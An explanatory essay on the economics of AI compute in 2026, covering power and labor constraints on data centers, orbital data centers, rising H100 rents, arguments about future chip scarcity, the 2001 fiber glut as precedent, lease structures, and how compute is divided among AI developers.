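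A site without a grid connection needs more generating capacity than its chips draw. Patel adds 20% to 30% for cooling and electrical losses, assumes that turbines deliver about 90% of their rated power, and mentions a reserve of about 20%. For one gigawatt of chips:

1 × 1.25 ÷ 0.9 × 1.2 ≈ 1.67 gigawatts of generators

Patel expects the world to add about 150 gigawatts of AI capacity from 2026 through 2028. If half of that capacity generates its own power, that half will need about 125 gigawatts of generators, which existing orders could plausibly cover. His case is weaker for 2030, when he thinks chipmakers could supply enough chips for 200 gigawatts in a single year. That would take about 330 gigawatts of generators if every site were off the grid, while the three makers of large turbines can produce only about 60 gigawatts a year for all their customers. Patel answers that flexible use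 of the American grid could free another 200 gigawatts, but that would be a one-time gain.

Builders would also run short of workers. The 1.2-gigawatt site at Abilene had about 5,000 workers at its peak, so 100 gigawatts built the same way would need over 400,000, about half the number of electricians in the country. Patel calls labor a "humongous constraint" and expects electricians' wages to double or triple. He proposes having Asian factories assemble whole rows of servers with their power and cooling, which would leave much less wiring and plumbing to do on site.

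### What electricity costs compared with chips

In March 2026, a gigawatt of AI computing rented for about $10 billion to $13 billion a year. Rents have risen since, so take a range of $10 billion to $15 billion. Suppose the site runs at full power all year, uses 20% extra for cooling and losses, and pays 8 cents per kilowatt-hour:

- 1.2 million kilowatts × 8,760 hours ≈ 10.5 billion kilowatt-hours
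- 10.5 billion × $0.08 ≈ $840 million

| Price per kilowatt-hour | Yearly bill | Share of $10 billion rent | Share of $15 billion rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | $530 million | 5% | 4% |
| 8 cents | $840 million | 8% | 6% |
| 16 cents | $1.7 billion | 17% | 11% |

If the price doubles from 8 to 16 cents, the owner can recover the whole increase by raising the rent 6% to 8%. Patel similarly calculates that doubling the price of power would raise the cost of running an H100 from $1.40 an hour to $1.50, or about 7%. A developer who already pays tens of billions of dollars for chips won't abandon them because of such a small increase.

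Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated that a year's delay would reduce the lifetime value of a 100-megawatt American data center by about $550 million, out of $10 billion, while doubling the price of electricity would reduce it by $441 million. The delay costs much less than a year's revenue because most of that revenue is postponed rather than lost. They conclude that time "swamps every other factor". That is too strong, because doubling the price would do 80% as much damage. Delay still matters more in practice, since year-long delays are common and electricity prices rarely double for good.

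Developers buy expensive generators to avoid delay. Patel says some cost up to $3,500 per kilowatt, compared with $1,500 for an efficient gas plant. For a site that needs 1.2 gigawatts, that difference adds $2.4 billion. If a year's delay costs a gigawatt site $5.5 billion, ten times the Carnegie estimate, the developer recovers the extra cost if the generators bring the site into operation about five months sooner.

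A shortage of power mainly delays data centers. Developers will pay whatever the power costs, so if rising prices decided who got it, they would rarely be the buyers who gave up. But a developer can't outbid the projects ahead of it for a grid connection, because the operator assigns places by date of application. It also can't buy a transformer that nobody has made yet.

This conclusion depends on high rents. The Carnegie model assumes that 100 megawatts earn nearly $200 million a month, or about $24 billion a year per gigawatt, which is about twice the rents above. If revenue is lower, a delay costs less and the price of electricity matters more. If a glut of chips cut the rent to $3 billion, the $840 million electricity bill would take 28% of it, and expensive power could put some sites out of business.

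### Local opposition

Developers can't always buy permission to build. *The Acid Age*, from Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy newsletter, reports that states are imposing moratoriums on the largest projects. In October 2026, according to the trade publication DCD, a state senator proposed a three-year ban on new data centers in Virginia, which has one of the highest concentrations of them in the country. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) reports that opposition and shortages of equipment and skilled labor threaten even projects backed by big technology companies. It cites a Goldman Sachs prediction that only 50% to 60% of planned capacity will come online.

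In at least one city, good evidence supports residents' complaints about air pollution. After xAI installed its turbines in Memphis, reportedly without pollution controls, nitrogen dioxide levels rose sharply in nearby neighborhoods. The gas can aggravate lung disease.

The evidence on whether data centers raise electricity bills is mixed. A new data center can raise other customers' bills if the utility has to build lines for it, or lower them if it helps pay for existing lines with spare capacity. From 2020 to 2025, prices often rose less in states with many data centers than in the country as a whole. But in early 2026, wholesale prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest were 76% higher than a year earlier, and an independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centers. Some analysts instead blame the forecasts of PJM, the region's grid operator, since Texas also has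 many new data centers and its prices rose much less.

Patel doesn't expect permits to limit how much gets built, because the United States has 50 states and developers can go to remote parts of Texas, Wyoming or New Mexico. So far, opposition seems to move projects more than it stops them. Developers can keep relocating as long as enough places accept them, but a long transmission line still needs the consent of landowners and local governments along its route. Gas generators on site avoid the line but cause more of the pollution that people object to.

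### Whether power or chips set the pace

In March 2025, CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* called electricity supply "the most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity. Epoch AI was less alarmed in an August 2024 study of whether training runs could keep growing until 2030. It found that power and chip production were the tightest limits, but that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 400 times the largest known run of late 2026, would probably still be feasible. Epoch expected single sites of 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, and Colossus 2 had already passed 1 gigawatt by 2026.

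The largest sites have grown quickly despite the queues. According to Epoch AI, the record for IT power at one data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3-fold a year. The record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year. The ratio of the two growth rates is about 1.4, which matches the 40% yearly gain in AI hardware's energy efficiency reported in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

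If the record for power keeps doubling at that rate, it will pass 7 gigawatts, the capacity of the largest American power plant, in about two years. Developers could then split a training run between sites. Epoch AI has outlined a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, though it expects companies to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

A few record-breaking sites don't prove that everyone can get power, but the behavior of chip buyers in 2026 suggests that power was not the main limit. Buyers accepted far higher memory prices and asked TSMC for more wafers than it could make. They would have ordered fewer chips if they had expected them to sit in storage. Nadella's complaint in late 2025 more likely reflects one company's buildings falling behind its chip deliveries than an industry with more chips than it could ever power.

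Delays in getting power leave the world with less compute at any given time. Capacity still grows at the same rate if the delays stay the same length, but it would grow more slowly if they kept getting longer.

### Data centers in orbit

Some companies want to put data centers in space to avoid grid connections, neighbors and permits. Solar panels in a suitable orbit get nearly constant sunlight. *Why Silicon Valley is betting big on data centres in space* (O'Callaghan, 2026) reports that Philip Johnston, chief executive of the startup Starcloud, also says orbital data centers wouldn't use fresh water for cooling. Musk argues that nobody could get permits for hundreds of gigawatts of power plants on Earth.

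Actual projects are still tiny. Starcloud launched its first satellite, which is the size of a small fridge and carries one advanced Nvidia chip, in November 2025. *Starcloud raises $250M to build AI data centers in orbit* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the company raised the money in August 2026. At the price of a data center on the ground, $250 million would pay for less than 7 megawatts, before launch costs. By June, SpaceX was planning its first orbital data center, which *SpaceX's First-Ever Orbital Data Center Is Coming With A Powerful Payload* (Kenney, 2026) describes. *SpaceX Just Revealed That Orbital Data Centers Will Be Here Sooner* (Griessel, 2026) reports that the company's computing satellites may arrive by 2027. Google is also exploring orbital data centers.

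Removing heat is hard in space, even though space is cold, because there is no air or water to carry it away as there is on Earth. A satellite can only radiate its heat as infrared light. An ideal flat radiator at 60°C gives off about 1,400 watts per square meter, counting both faces, so a gigawatt of chips would need about 0.7 square kilometers of radiator. Powering those chips would take about 3 square kilometers of solar panels, if the panels turn a quarter of the sunlight into electricity.

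Splitting the hardware among many small satellites makes each one easier to build, but chips on different satellites then have to communicate by laser. Today's Starlink satellites exchange about 100 gigabits a second, which is slower than the network connection of a single AI chip on the ground. The slower links matter less for models that fit on one satellite than for the largest models, which would need many.

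Repairs are another difficulty. Patel says about 15% of newly installed Blackwell chips need attention, from replugging to being sent back to the manufacturer. Musk replies that chips rarely fail after an initial period, so SpaceX could find the bad ones on the ground. Patel accepts this but estimates that testing the chips, taking the system apart, launching it and starting it up again could take an extra six months.

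Those six months could cost more than the free electricity saves. Over a useful life of five years, a gigawatt of chips earns $50 billion to $75 billion at the rents above, so losing six months would cost $5 billion to $7.5 billion. Power for a site on Earth would cost about $4.2 billion over the same five years, at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The comparison changes if the alternative on Earth is a two-year wait for the grid, but a developer facing that wait can usually get gas engines sooner.

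Putting data centers in orbit also would not ease the chip shortage, since each chip sent to space is one fewer on the ground. Engineers on Earth may even get more computing from each wafer by running the chips at higher power with elaborate liquid cooling, which would be harder in space. Patel guesses that doubling the power might yield 20% more computing.

DCD's *Orbital data centers?* suggests that governments' strategic priorities may be creating lasting demand for orbital computing, so some may be built anyway. Patel thinks large data centers in orbit won't make economic sense this decade but eventually will, when chips are plentiful and the best sites on Earth are taken.

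## The rising rent of an H100

The rent on a one-year contract for an Nvidia H100 rose about 40% in the six months to April 2026, and in late November the four-year-old chip was still renting for almost $3 an hour. Nvidia launched the H100 in September 2022 and has since released several better chips. Computing hardware usually loses value quickly once its successors arrive, and until late 2025 most people in the business expected H100 rents to keep falling as Blackwell chips came into service.

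### H100 rents since 2023

SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* has the longest series. The table shows hourly prices on one-year contracts, from the 25th to the 75th percentile of the firm's survey.

| Period | Rent per hour |
|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $2.70 to $3.40 |
| April to June 2024 | $2.20 to $2.50 |
| April to June 2025 | $1.80 to $2.10 |
| October 2025 | $1.45 to $1.95 |
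| January 2026 | $1.50 to $2.05 |
| February 2026 | $1.80 to $2.35 |
| April 2026 | $2.10 to $2.70 |

The figures for later months cover shorter rentals, which usually cost more. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) cites a price of $3.28 on September 7 from the trading platform Ornn, up 22% in a month. In mid-October, an index of completed rentals was at $2.74, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026). *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives $2.95 for November 28. Nebius raised its list price from $3.85 to $4.50 at the start of October, according to *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%* (钛媒体). These numbers measure different things, so they show roughly what the rent was in the autumn but very little about whether it was rising or falling.

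Some indexes also don't show the rise earlier in the year. SemiAnalysis' composite, which mixes contract prices with cloud companies' posted rates, was $2.84 in October 2025 and $2.80 in March 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) explains that cloud companies seldom change their on-demand prices, so when demand rises, the chips sell out and the price stays the same. On-demand H100s had sold out by February. In March, the firm asked cloud companies for a cluster of just 64 older chips, and half had none left. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

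Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis estimates that an H100 costs its owner about $1.40 an hour over five years. Epoch AI's construction costs give the same figure. At $38 billion for a gigawatt that holds 688,000 H100s, each chip's share is about $55,000, or $1.26 an hour over five years. Electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, with 20% extra for cooling and electrical losses, adds 14 cents. The exact match is partly luck, because this calculation leaves out staff and interest and treats the building as worthless after five years. In October 2025, a quarter of one-year contracts paid $1.45 or less, so those owners were barely covering their costs. At the April midpoint of $2.40, an owner made a profit of about a dollar an hour.

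### Replacement cost and the value of the work

One way to value an old chip is to ask what the same output would cost on a new one. Temple 8's *The Architecture of the Future*, an investor's post, puts Nvidia's B200 at about 12,300 tokens a second and the H100 at about 3,000, so one B200 produces about as much as four H100s. The comparison favors the B200, which reaches that speed in a 4-bit number format that the H100 lacks. By the same arithmetic as before, a Blackwell processor costs its owner about $2 an hour. If anyone could get as many as they wanted at that price, nobody would pay more than about 50 cents an hour for an H100. The owner would still run it, since the electricity costs only 14 cents an hour, but would never earn back the purchase price. Skeptics in 2025 expected roughly this outcome.

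But buyers can't have as many as they like, and the rent then depends on what the work is worth. Suppose the world has 300 H100s and 100 B200s, which together can do as much as 700 H100s. Customers want three kinds of work done:

- 500 H100s' worth of jobs that bring in $5 per H100-hour
- 400 H100s' worth of jobs that bring in $3
- 1,000 H100s' worth of jobs that bring in $1

The chips can do all the $5 jobs and half of the $3 jobs. Customers with the other $3 jobs would pay up to $3 for an H100, so an H100 rents for $3 and a B200 for $12, regardless of what either cost to make. If Nvidia then delivers another 250 B200s, the chips can also do some of the $1 jobs, and the H100's rent falls to $1. It falls to the replacement cost of 50 cents only when everyone with a job worth more than that has a chip.

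So the least valuable job that still gets a chip sets the rent, and the $5 jobs in this example don't affect it. A shortage also raises the rents of old and new chips together. In the real market, the H100 has still lost value relative to the B200. It rented for about half as much as a B200 in early September, but by November 28 a B200 cost $9.52 an hour, 3.2 times the H100's $2.95.

SemiAnalysis adds some practical reasons why old chips kept their value. H100s remain good value for certain kinds of training. The jump in memory prices made new servers so expensive that some operators delayed or abandoned their projects, which kept new supply off the market. Some customers renewed two- and three-year-old H100 contracts at the original rate, and a few signed up through 2028. SemiAnalysis earns money by helping AI companies find chips to rent, but its account is consistent with rental prices.

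### Dwarkesh Patel's case for much more expensive compute

In July 2026, Dwarkesh Patel argued that an H100 might eventually rent for 15 times its price at the time. He noted that Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year while AI companies' compute grew only threefold. If both trends continued, Anthropic would be taking in $1 trillion by the end of 2027, and each unit of compute would have to earn 3.3 times as much as a year earlier. Patel was asking what would have to be true for this to happen, not predicting that it would.

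A company can earn more from its chips by using them to serve customers instead of training models, but it soon falls behind if it stops training. It can also raise its profit margin. Patel thinks Anthropic already keeps more than 80% of what customers pay to use its Fable model, so compute costs less than 20 cents of each dollar. If revenue per unit of compute rose 3.3-fold and rents didn't change, compute would cost about 6 cents of each dollar, for a margin of about 94%. Patel doubts a company could keep that margin while competitors sell similar models, so he concludes that much of the money would go to the owners of the chips through higher rents.

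He then imagines an AI that runs on one H100 and is as good as a human software engineer. If a human engineer costs $250,000 a year, he reasons, the chip should rent for that much, or about $28.50 for each of the year's 8,760 hours. Patel's multiple of 15 implies a starting rent of $1.90, which is lower than most of the prices above. The $28.50 figure is a little under ten times the late November price of $2.95.

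Patel argues that large customers already pay a premium, citing a report that Google rents 110,000 Blackwell chips from SpaceX for $900 million a month. That is $8,182 per chip per month, or about $11.20 an hour, which he says was roughly twice the spot price (the price of a short rental that starts immediately). Each chip has the computing power of 2.53 H100s, so Google pays about $4.40 an hour for the equivalent of one H100. Google is also paying for security and scale that spot rentals can't offer, so the price doesn't reflect scarcity alone.

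The $250,000 figure depends heavily on how much work one chip can do. A person works about 2,000 hours a year, so $250,000 a year is $125 an hour. An H100 that matched an engineer's hourly output day and night would do more than four people's work and be worth over $1 million a year, so Patel's figure is low on his own assumption. But if matching one engineer takes 40 H100s, each H100-hour would be worth about $3, which is roughly what it rents for now. Renting that many at $2.50 an hour each would cost about as much as the AI that OpenAI's median researcher uses. The argument holds only if AI models are both as good as an engineer and cheap to run.

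Patel also expects expensive chips to favor the best models. A related pattern in economics is the Alchian–Allen effect, in which adding the same fixed cost to a good product and a mediocre one makes the good one relatively cheaper. Suppose a strong model finishes a job in one hour on a chip and its maker charges a $3 fee on top of the rent, while a weaker model takes two hours and its maker charges $1. At a rent of $2 an hour, the job costs $5 with either model. At $20 an hour, it costs $23 with the strong model and $41 with the weak one, so the strong model's maker could raise its fee by up to $18 before losing the customer.

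### Who would collect an engineer's pay

Readers of Dwarkesh Patel's blog replied that he had confused value with price. One argued that an engineer's salary shows what the work is worth, while an H100's rent depends on who captures that value, and that competition between AI companies should push the rent down. The same reader pointed to Bitcoin mining, where all miners share a fixed reward. Each new machine reduces what the others earn until no profit is left, except when mining chips are scarce and their makers take the profit.

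The distinction is right, but competition between AI companies wouldn't lower the rent by itself. If every chip is in use, a company that halves its prices attracts customers it can't serve. To serve them, it has to bid against its rivals to rent more chips. That competition reduces the AI companies' margins and benefits the chip owners. The Bitcoin example supports this, as the reader more or less admits, because AI chips are scarce now and the total they can earn isn't fixed.

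The bigger problem for Patel is that high-value work sets the rent only if there is enough of it to keep all the chips busy. The world had about 34 million H100-equivalents operating in late 2026. Renting them all at $250,000 each would cost $8.5 trillion a year, nearly two-thirds of all wages and salaries in the United States. If capacity grows 2.6-fold again, the same rent would total $22 trillion a year, more than all American wages. A rent of $28 an hour therefore requires AI to take over a very large share of well-paid work, and to keep taking over more as new chips arrive. Otherwise some chips go to less valuable work, and the rent of every chip falls.

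Some investors expect much higher rents. *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose hedge fund suffered ruinous losses on AI in the summer of 2026, told his backers he expects chips to rent for hundreds of dollars an hour as AI begins to improve itself. At $200 an hour for a Blackwell chip, renting the computing power in operation in late 2026 would cost over $23 trillion a year. That is possible if self-improving AI makes the whole economy much larger, but no rent paid so far supports the forecast.

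Cheap AI labor could also reduce the value of the work. Ten million new software engineers would presumably earn less than today's engineers. Patel replies that this argument resembles the "lump of labor" fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work. Economists generally find that skilled immigrants don't lower wages in the long run, because they bring new ideas and more specialization. He concedes that AI might arrive too fast for the comparison with immigration to hold.

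His readers gave good reasons to doubt the comparison. Immigrants spend their wages and create demand for other people's work, while an AI engineer buys nothing. American engineers' pay also reflects housing costs and immigration limits, which have nothing to do with chips. And physical processes limit the speed of a lot of valuable work, so an AI that designs a drug in an afternoon still has to wait for the trial. One reader suggested that the $250,000 might fall to $50,000 once AI engineers are common, which would be about $5.70 an hour, or almost double the late-November rent. So even if engineers' work lost 80% of its value, Patel would still be right that H100s will become more expensive, though wrong about how much.

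### Better software, and a famous bet on scarcity

Patel's argument is weak where he predicts that high rents would price out many current uses of AI, such as making short videos. The cost of a fixed level of AI performance has been falling about 13-fold a year. If software and competition kept up that pace while rents rose tenfold, the same video would cost 23% less after a year. Video makers could be outbid for chips only if they weren't willing to pay even that lower price.

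Whether better software lowers the rent depends on how strong the rebound effect is. Cheap Chinese models that anyone can download don't avoid high rents, because they run on the same chips, but they do help where a small model can replace a large one. However, another reader observed that ten copies of a strong model can solve some tasks that a thousand copies of a weaker one can't.

Forecasts of scarcity have a bad reputation, partly because of a bet that Patel brings up. In 1980, the biologist Paul Ehrlich bet the economist Julian Simon that the prices of five metals (copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten) would rise over the next ten years as the population grew. The bet was on a notional $1,000 worth of the metals, and the loser would pay the change in price after inflation. All five became cheaper, and in 1990 Ehrlich mailed Simon a check for $576.07. High prices had led companies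 to open new mines and find substitutes.

Patel notes that Ehrlich would have won in some other decades, and he argues that metals are a poor comparison because compute supply responds more slowly to price. He is probably right about the next few years, when the output of EUV machines is largely fixed. But his scenario for 2028 gives the world about two years to adapt, compared with the ten that Ehrlich and Simon allowed. He also expects compute to become cheap eventually, once robots can make computers from sand and copper, so over Simon's time scale the two don't disagree.

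### The fiber-optic glut of 2001

One of copper's substitutes was optical fiber, which carried telephone calls and internet traffic as pulses of light, but soon there was a glut of fiber too.

In the late 1990s, American telecom companies believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. WorldCom, one of the largest carriers, did much to spread this figure, which had been true for a time in 1995 and 1996. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at AT&T's research laboratory, found that growth had since slowed to about one doubling a year. Doubling every 100 days means growing about 12.5-fold a year, so over three years a company that trusted WorldCom's figure would have planned for almost 2,000 times as much traffic, when the real increase was about eightfold.

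Telecom companies invested more than $500 billion in the five years after Congress deregulated the industry in 1996, most of it borrowed. Equipment makers helped them borrow, and Lucent, the largest American one, committed about $8 billion in loans to its customers. Engineers also learned to send many colors of light through one fiber at once, which raised its capacity about a hundredfold without any digging. By 2001, less than 3% of the country's fiber capacity was in use, according to an estimate by the investment bank Merrill Lynch. Some of the spare capacity was sensible, because digging the trench is most of the cost and a company may as well lay extra fibers while it is open. But prices collapsed and the companies couldn't repay their debts. Global Crossing, which owned cables under the Atlantic and Pacific, went bankrupt in January 2002 owing $12.4 billion. WorldCom, which was in the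 middle of an accounting scandal, followed in July owing about $41 billion.

Bandwidth became cheap and so plentiful that people sending data no longer had to compete for it. An investor from Singapore bought more than 60% of Global Crossing for $250 million, and the company's cables kept working. The lenders and shareholders who had funded the networks bore the cost of the oversupply.

AI in 2026 resembles this boom in its borrowing and in its dependence on forecasts of very fast growth. But telecom companies built far ahead of demand, while cloud companies had sold out of H100s by February. A network that is 3% full takes about five years to fill if traffic doubles every year. If AI companies ended up with 50% more chips than they could use and nobody added more, demand growing at the same rate would absorb the surplus in seven months.

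Chips also age much faster than fiber. A fiber lasts for decades, and its owner can increase its capacity by replacing the equipment at each end. An H100's performance is fixed while newer chips improve, so its owner can't wait ten years for demand to catch up. A glut of chips should be shorter than the fiber glut, but anyone who bought the chips cheaply would get less lasting value from them.

How long a company expects a chip to stay useful also affects its reported profits. Writing off a $30,000 chip over six years instead of three lowers the recorded cost from $10,000 a year to $5,000, which raises reported profits for the first three years. The investor Michael Burry has accused big technology companies of inflating their profits by writing chips off too slowly. As 정 notes, the H100's rent in its fifth year on the market is evidence against him, but that rent is high only while new chips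 are scarce. If they were plentiful, an H100 would rent for 50 cents an hour, and six years would be far too long a write-off period.

### Short leases and long loans

In October 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that a gigawatt of AI infrastructure costs about $50 billion and brings in $40 billion a year. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares his figures with what chip owners report. The last column converts the yearly revenue into an hourly rent, at roughly 478 Blackwell processors per megawatt.

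| Contract | Yearly revenue per megawatt | Per processor-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 6 months (CoreWeave) | About $40 million | $9.50 |
| 3 years (IREN) | Over $20 million | Over $4.80 |
| 5 years (IREN to Nvidia) | $18.2 to $18.7 million | $4.30 to $4.50 |
| 5 years (Nscale, average) | $13.5 million | $3.20 |
| 5 years (IREN to Microsoft) | $9.7 million | $2.30 |

Customers therefore do pay Huang's $40 billion, but only on contracts of a few months. Five-year contracts cost between a quarter and a half as much. Spread over five years, construction alone costs $8.6 million to $11.4 million per megawatt a year, which Microsoft's contract may not cover. Part of the gap comes from timing, since Microsoft signed in November 2025, when rents were near their lowest. The rest suggests that neither landlords nor tenants expect Huang's price to last.

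Cloud companies accept the lower price because a long contract helps them borrow. SemiAnalysis explains that a cloud company can use a five-year contract to get a five-year bank loan, which removes most of its risk from falling rents. Sometimes a large company such as Microsoft signs the contract and passes the computing on to an AI company, which makes the loan much safer for the bank. Many of the telecom companies had no such customers when they borrowed. But a long contract only protects the lender if the customer can pay, and many of the customers are AI companies that still depend on investors' money.

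Short leases leave owners exposed to falling rents, but those already renting out chips in 2026 have had time to recover their costs, and the ones that have done so can survive a crash. At $9 an hour, a Blackwell processor earns about $79,000 in a year, which covers its full share of the data center's cost. Сизов reports Ornn's estimate that a B200 pays for itself in about nine months. Companies that borrow now to open data centers in 2028 face more risk, because they are paying high prices for memory and servers and will have earned nothing if rents fall before then.

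Nvidia has taken on some of this risk. According to Сизов, it has committed up to $118 billion to back its data-center customers and promised to buy up to $32 billion of computing from certain cloud companies if they can't find enough other business. Lucent's loans to its customers are an uncomfortable precedent. Such guarantees cost little while rents are high, but they come due when customers are failing and Nvidia's own sales are probably falling too.

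### How to recognize a glut

Some rents slipped in November 2026. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, collects the signs:

- SpaceX cut its asking price for small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12.
- Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, a slightly newer version of the H100. SpaceX then offered them for early 2027 at about $5, when the going rate was $6.53.
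- On Ornn's index, the B300 had fallen 24% since mid-October, and the B200 about 9% since early November.
- JPMorgan expects shipments of AI chips to rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027.

A new American rule also stopped Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in Southeast Asia, which freed those chips for others. Finn Puklowski, who runs the cloud company General Compute, guesses that about a gigawatt will return to the market, which he doesn't think is enough to cause a serious surplus. Ornn's head of markets told the same reporters that on-demand rents had dipped once when the rule came in. Even after the dip, a B200 rented for $8.92 in early December, up from $6.38 three months before. SemiAnalysis's index showed a smaller rise, from $5.52 to $6.62. The two indexes differ by a third for the same chip, so a 9% fall on one of them is weak evidence of a change in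 the market.

These prices are also still several times what the chips cost to own. In a glut, the B200's rent would fall toward $2 and the H100's below $1.40. Cloud companies rarely change their posted prices, so the share of idle chips is a better early sign. Another would be short leases becoming cheaper than five-year ones, which would mean that owners were struggling to rent out chips they already had. SpaceX's 50,000 H200s offer a small test. If SpaceX finds tenants for them at $5, that would suggest Anthropic moved only because it had better chips to move to.

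Customers' spending is a more worrying sign. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that companies are using more AI while their spending on it has slowed sharply, because OpenAI and Anthropic are in a price war and open models are cheap. Ara Kharazian, an economist at Ramp, which tracks business expenses, finds that the heaviest users are slowing their spending fastest. By Parekh's figures, B200 rents rose 48% between late August and late November while Anthropic's token prices fell 49%. A company that rents at the market rate and sells at those prices would need to get 2.9 times as many tokens from each chip to keep rent at the same share of its revenue.

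Nobody can keep that up for long without much better software. Patel's argument also depends on the opposite happening, with each chip bringing in more money as AI improves. If spending stays flat through 2027 while shipments rise by 43%, rents must fall. But if AI companies find customers for more valuable work, as they did in the first eight months of 2026, the three months of weak spending will look temporary.

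Unsold chips are harder to interpret. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a "sudden overhang of supply" in recent weeks. Servers can pile up for lack of customers or for lack of powered buildings to put them in. Rents can show which is happening. They hold up if buildings are the problem, because the chips already running stay scarce, but fall while the servers pile up if customers are the problem.

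## Two AI companies, Chinese developers and the division of supply

When chips are scarce, OpenAI and Anthropic can usually outbid other customers for them. Chinese developers often can't get the best chips at any price, because American law restricts who may sell or rent to them. In both cases, a developer's access to chips depends on how the supply is divided as well as how large it is.

### Why rivals keep buying

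Economists call a good positional when its value to one owner depends on how much of it others have. Compute is partly positional for AI companies because customers prefer the best model, and a company needs compute to build a better model than its rivals.

Suppose two companies each rent one gigawatt of compute for $10 billion a year and split $100 billion of sales equally. If one had twice as much compute as the other, it would have the better model and take three-quarters of the sales.

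| Compute | Company A's profit | Company B's profit |
|---|---|---|
| One gigawatt each | $40 billion | $40 billion |
| A has two, B has one | $55 billion | $15 billion |
| Two gigawatts each | $30 billion | $30 billion |

Company A gains by doubling its compute, and Company B then has to double too. Neither has gained on the other, and each earns $10 billion less than when they started. Each still wants more compute, because going from two gigawatts to four costs $20 billion and would win $25 billion of sales if the other company did not expand.

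The example assumes that total sales stay fixed, but better models attract more customers. If sales rose to $120 billion when both companies doubled, each would make $40 billion again, and their customers would have better AI.

### How much compute OpenAI and Anthropic use

Neither company came close to dominating the market at the end of 2025. The table compares Epoch AI's estimates, published in September 2026, with the 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents then in operation.

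| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% to 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% to 13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% to 10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% to 8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic together had 18% to 24%, slightly more than the 15% to 20% that Epoch AI had estimated in May. Much of the rest ran smaller companies' models, or the systems that choose which posts and advertisements social media users see. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI chips but rented many of them out, including some to Anthropic. The figure for Anthropic is less reliable than the one for OpenAI because it is based on a memo to investors in which OpenAI described its competitor.

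Epoch estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about 4.5-fold in 2025 and Anthropic's 5.7-fold, while the world's stock of compute tripled.

In August 2026, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis told Dwarkesh Patel that the two companies were taking about 30% of the capacity added that year and would take 40% to 50% in 2027. He expected each to have more than 5 gigawatts by the end of 2026. If each had about 6, the pair would have added 8.6 of the year's 30 gigawatts, which is consistent with his 30%.

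His forecast of over 200 gigawatts worldwide by the end of 2028 implies about 80 at the end of 2026, compared with the 34 that Epoch's data suggest. If the two companies have 12 gigawatts between them, their share is 15% of his total and 35% of Epoch's. The 15% figure probably understates their share of actual computation, since much of their equipment is new and does more work per watt.

### Revenue per megawatt and rent per megawatt

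Compute usually rents for $10 million to $15 million per megawatt a year. At that price, anyone can rent some, download a free Chinese model such as Moonshot's Kimi and sell access to it for slightly more than the rent. Such a business can't afford to pay $25 million per megawatt, but Anthropic can, because by Dylan Patel's estimate it has earned as much as $50 million a year from each megawatt that serves its customers.

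This explains why some AI developers rent chips to their competitors. SpaceX owns xAI, which makes the Grok models, but Epoch AI reports that SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic its whole Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. That is more than twice what Anthropic spent on cloud computing in 2025. SpaceX evidently expected to earn more from renting those chips to Anthropic than from running its own models on them.

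But $50 million overstates what Anthropic could pay for all its compute. Dylan Patel says AI companies typically use about 40% of their compute to serve customers, 50% for research and 10% to develop the models they release. At those proportions, $50 million per megawatt used to serve customers averages out to $20 million per megawatt rented. Anthropic can pay $40 million per megawatt for a little extra capacity and still profit if it uses all of that capacity to serve customers. If it paid that price for all its compute, it would lose at least $20 million per megawatt.

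He thinks the two companies would have to pay $25 million to $50 million per megawatt to get most of the world's new compute in 2028. With 40% of it serving customers, they would need to earn $63 million to $125 million per serving megawatt to cover the rent. He expects this revenue to reach perhaps $70 million or $80 million by the end of 2027, so the lower part of that range looks affordable but the top doesn't. His estimates of current revenue in the interview vary from $30 million to over $60 million.

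Several things could weaken the companies' bids:

- **Competition on price.** If each megawatt still produced the same number of tokens, the 49% fall in Anthropic's token prices that autumn would turn $50 million of revenue into about $26 million.
- **Unreleased models.** In August, OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their strongest models over safety concerns, which gave competitors time to catch up. Both have released stronger models since, but longer delays would cost them more.
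- **Owners who won't sell.** Google, Meta and Amazon have their own uses for chips and may not want to rent most of them to two competitors.
- **Suppliers who raise prices.** If Nvidia and the memory makers see AI companies earning five times the rent, they can charge more for their parts.

Long contracts, however, hold rents down. Dylan Patel expects them to keep the rent for most compute under $20 million per megawatt even at the end of 2027. SpaceX and Meta can wait for higher rents because they have enough money to build before finding a customer.

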